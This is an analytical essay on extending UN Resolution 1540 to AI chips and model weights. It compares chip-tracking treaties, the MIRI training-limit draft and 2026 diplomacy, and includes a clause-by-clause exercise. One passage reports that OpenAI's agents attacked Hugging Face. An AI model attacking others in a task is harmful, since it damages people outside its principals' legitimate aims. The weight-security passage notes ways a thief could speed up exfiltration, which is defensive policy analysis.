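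Punzi considers the exclusion of dual-use technology an important gap and wants the Council to extend the resolution to AI explicitly. The gap exists for means of delivery but is narrower for the goods covered by paragraph 3, because these include technology on "national control lists" that could help someone make these weapons. A government could therefore add advanced chips or weights to its own list and treat them as covered, but a government without such a list could reasonably deny having any duty to control them.

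Punzi also suggests that generative AI could itself become a weapon of mass destruction, for example by spreading political disinformation. Propaganda can do great harm, but prosecutors could not apply a ban on it the way they apply a ban on sarin.

### Why AI controls could turn the resolution against states

Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a journal about the resolution called *1540 Compass*, argues that an item's description, declared use and destination tell a licensing officer less about AI than about other goods:

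- Control lists do not generally include AI as such, and general techniques are hard to list. In 2020 the United States restricted certain software for analysing geographical images, partly by describing the type of neural network it used. Ride-hailing companies and others saw this as a description of a very common technique.
- A buyer can retrain a model for a purpose that the licence application never mentioned. In one study, researchers took a surveillance model trained on daytime pictures and adapted it to infrared images at night, without needing all the original data.
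- Software can reach a buyer by email, and a buyer can rent chips in another country, so the destination of the hardware reveals little.

The remaining factor is the buyer. Governments agree about a few well-known terrorist groups, but they tend to judge other buyers according to their own rivalries. If an exporting state refuses to supply a foreign company, the company's government may conclude that the exporter sees its country as a competitor. Kim therefore worries that AI controls would gradually move the resolution's focus from non-state actors to states, a shift some governments already feared in 2004.

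The American rule of November 2026 supports Kim's concern, because it restricts rentals according to where a customer's parent company is based. Kim wants governments to agree on how to distinguish non-state actors from state actors. That would help with front companies, but it would not settle whether a private Chinese firm counts as a state actor when American officials think China's government can direct it.

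### A new resolution or a wider reading of the old one

Nicolini writes in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that the Security Council could update Resolution 1540 or adopt a separate resolution on emerging technologies. Her main concern is AI-enabled weapons, such as the drones that fighters used in Libya.

Nicolini does not treat such drones as equivalent to weapons of mass destruction. She argues that governments need rules for AI-enabled drones and targeting software too, because armed groups can get them much more easily than nuclear or chemical weapons. Her argument supports some kind of rule, but it is a weaker reason to use Resolution 1540, which governments accepted partly because its subject was narrow.

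Any permanent member of the Security Council could veto either an amendment to Resolution 1540 or a separate resolution. A separate resolution seems safer, because reopening the 2004 text would let governments renegotiate wording that most have come to accept. A new resolution could also set its technical thresholds in an annex that experts update every year.

Interpreting the existing text more broadly does not require a Council vote. Governments could add AI items to their own control lists, and the 1540 Committee could ask about them in the review due by December 2027. But any Committee member could block the question, and states could ignore it.

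### Chips in exchange for inspections

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new international agency would set safety and security standards for training the largest models and monitor whether countries meet them. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The rule is status-based, since any country could in principle qualify.

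Belfield would introduce it in four stages:

1. Companies report each transfer of an advanced chip to a registry. Reports from just six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. The last recorded holder is responsible if a chip goes missing, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips, such as a way to verify their location.
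4. Members withhold advanced chips from countries that do not take part in the agency.

The burden on ordinary trade would be small. Belfield cites an estimate that the affected chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 chips overall.

He concedes that the agreement could attract the same complaint as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly divides states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. He expects that large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it. He replies that American export controls already affect the whole market and will probably continue, and that the agreement would at least give the countries they shut out, including China, a way to earn access.

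That reply is less convincing for China, because Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies. China would then have to open its data centres to a body run by its rivals. The incentive for other buyers has also weakened since he wrote, because the United Arab Emirates gained easier access to American chips without any international inspection of how it regulates AI. A valuable customer may prefer to negotiate its own terms, as India did with the nuclear suppliers.

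Belfield's proposal also assumes that better models will continue to need more computing power. He says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if developers found much more efficient methods or learned to train large models across many small sites. Open-weight models are another problem, because a country excluded from the agreement could download a recent model without training it.

### Keeping AI from "rogue actors"

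*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, relies more on national governments. Besides chip tracking, it calls for developers to protect weights from theft and build safeguards against misuse into their models. The major powers would restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seemed likely to give one country overwhelming power.

The plan needs help from China, which is itself a target of American chip controls. The plan's case for Chinese cooperation is that China has its own reasons to fear terrorists with advanced AI. This argument is weaker for embargoes on pariah states, because a government that protects a country from one embargo, as Russia has protected Iran and North Korea, is unlikely to help enforce another.

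### A limit on training in every country

In 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, proposed a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would stop everyone from building more powerful AI systems until it was safe to do so. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and accept the same limits as its other members.

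The draft prohibits training a model with more than 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of training runs above 10^22. The ban would have covered even DeepSeek-V3.2, whose estimated training total was about four times the 10^24 limit. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. A cluster of 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed on 16-bit numbers would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cluster within the size limit could not quickly reach the training limit. The American rule of November 2026 is much looser, since the 750 or so H100s that a data centre may rent to Chinese companies could perform 10^24 operations in less than six weeks.

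More efficient training methods could make these limits useless, so Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would find this ban harder to check than the number of chips in a building, because they cannot easily tell what a researcher is working on. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and say they wrote the draft to give research and policy a direction.

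Even willing governments would need equipment that both sides trusted. Aarne and Petrie suggest attaching two security processors to each chip, one made by each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A secret weakness in one processor would not be enough to defeat the control. They expect the duplication to be affordable; in their example, it raises security costs from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. Both blocs would still have to trust the casing that protects the comparison, so they suggest putting one bloc's casing inside the other's. The design is plausible, but no government has agreed to it.

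| Proposal | Who is bound | What it controls | Who verifies | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Security Council resolution | Every state | Whatever the Council can agree on | A committee, probably from states' own reports | There are none |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | States that join | Advanced chips and the largest training runs | A new international agency | No large purchases of advanced chips |
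| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Governments that choose to take part | Chips, weights and misuse of models | Mainly national agencies | Denial for "rogue actors", deterrence for rivals |
| MIRI draft treaty | States that join, led by the United States and China | Training, large chip clusters and some research | A technical body and national intelligence services | Restricted chip supplies, and action against dangerous projects |

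Only the first proposal would bind every state from the start. The MIRI draft would need nearly universal membership to work, because one country outside it with enough chips could continue the research the others had stopped.

### Exercise: Resolution 1540 rewritten for chips and weights

This exercise is an illustration, not an official proposal. It replaces weapons and their materials with AI chips and model weights in paragraph 2 and the four parts of paragraph 3. "Chips" here means advanced data centre chips above an agreed level of computing power, and "weights" means the weights of models that tests have shown could seriously help someone make a biological weapon.

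| Paragraph | Duty for chips | Duty for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2, criminal law | Punish theft, smuggling and false end-user statements. **Translates.** | Punish unauthorised copying. **Translates if theft law covers copies.** |
| 3(a), accounting | Register chips from factory to disposal. **Translates.** | Record every authorised copy and who can reach it. **Translates poorly.** |
| 3(b), physical protection | Guard data centres and warehouses. **Translates.** | Require computer security and staff vetting. **Translates in a different form.** |
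| 3(c), borders and trafficking | Check shipping papers and regulate brokers. **Translates in part.** | Search for files at the border. **Fails.** |
| 3(d), exports and end users | License sales and make cloud providers check customers. **Translates.** | License private transfers. **Fails once anyone publishes the weights.** |

To apply to chips, paragraph 2 has to prohibit obtaining them dishonestly or using them for a forbidden purpose, rather than possessing them. A state can ban private possession of nerve agent, but private companies own most AI chips, so the same ban would shut down the industry.

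Many theft laws concern taking an object from its owner, so they may not cover copying a model's weights. In 2012 an American appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had copied trading software from Goldman Sachs, partly because the source code did not count as stolen "goods" under the law that prosecutors had used. Congress later amended another law, on trade secrets, in response. Other countries might find similar gaps when they tried to prosecute someone for copying a model.

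The accounting duty in 3(a) suits chips well. *Domestic Controls* (2024), an issue of *1540 Compass*, describes it as keeping track of sensitive items from production to use, which is what a chip registry would do. If suppliers reported delivering 10,000 chips to a country and its data centres could show inspectors only 9,200, someone would have to explain the missing 800.

The same method cannot detect a copied model, but a developer can make copying slower. Suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte and the developer limits data leaving its secure network to one gigabyte an hour. A thief would need about six weeks to remove the file, which gives the developer time to notice. A thief could shorten that time by compressing the weights, or avoid the limit by carrying them out on a disk. For models, the duty is therefore mainly to keep them secure, which belongs under 3(b).

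Guards required under 3(b) would protect chips from burglars, but most diverted chips probably leave through sales that look legitimate. Model weights need this protection more than chips do. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels, the third of which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached that level. A universal duty would also have to cover cloud companies that store a copy of the weights for the developer, because a thief needs to steal only the least secure copy.

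Paragraph 3(c) also covers brokering, which is the part most useful for AI because customs checks would find few chips and no model weights. A state can punish a broker who arranges the sale of either, even if the goods never enter its territory.

The end-user checks in paragraph 3(d) of Resolution 1540 would have to cover rentals of computing power as well as sales of chips. Each provider would identify and report every customer, whatever its nationality, that rents more than an agreed amount, and governments would have to pool these reports to catch customers who split their orders among several providers. Developers who publish a model's weights don't know who downloads them, so they can't check end users. The only useful check is before publication, when a government can require tests and delay a dangerous release. Resolution 1540 has no direct equivalent of a duty to check models before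 publication.

Most countries could meet a universal duty with a fairly short law, because they have no leading developer and few large data centres. But even a short law may take years. *Domestic Controls* reports that American and EU advisers had reached their seventh workshop on drafting Vietnam's law on weapons of mass destruction twenty years after Resolution 1540 made such laws compulsory.

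### What governments were willing to discuss in 2026

France convened a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He also asked for common testing standards. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he wanted an international system for reporting serious incidents. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio went further and urged governments to create binding international frameworks (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*).

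Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, defended open models. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, it used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Each executive's advice suited his business, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Hugging Face distributes open ones. But Delangue's example shows a real drawback that any restriction on open weights would have to justify.

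Amodei's proposed ban would add little by itself, because the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 already cover biological weapons made by any method. Its value would depend on whether it also gave governments new duties, such as requiring developers to test their models for dangerous biological capabilities.

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council to focus on sharing best practices and helping countries build their own capacity, "not establishing a global regulatory scheme". The day before, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit on 19 November (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US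 Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)).

These statements make an American veto of a broad resolution likely, but the United States might accept a narrow resolution. Resolution 1540, which an American president proposed, also works through national laws rather than a global regulator. A similar resolution on AI could fit what Kratsios asked for but would be hard to reconcile with Trump's wording.

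China is more favourable to international rules in principle. In September 2025 its vice foreign minister told the UN Security Council that the world urgently needed consensus on governing AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). A universal duty would address China's complaint about export controls that single out countries.

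Beijing would find controls on model weights harder to accept. President Xi Jinping has urged countries to use open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Chinese models with published weights attract users abroad and give poorer countries an alternative to American services. A duty to restrict dangerous weights, even one that named no country, would therefore limit something China is promoting.

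The United States and China made some progress in late September, when they announced a dialogue on AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official accounts, which commit them to exchanging views on risks and benefits but not to any limits on chips or models. Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

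Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's official account was more general and reported Xi as saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day.

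The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods could still help a later agreement, because governments would need to agree on what makes a model dangerous before they could write a duty to control it. A resolution limited to AI-assisted biological weapons probably has the best chance of passing in the Council. To change much, it would have to require developers to test whether their models can help make such weapons before publishing the weights. The United States might reject that clause as global regulation, and China might see it as a threat to its open models.
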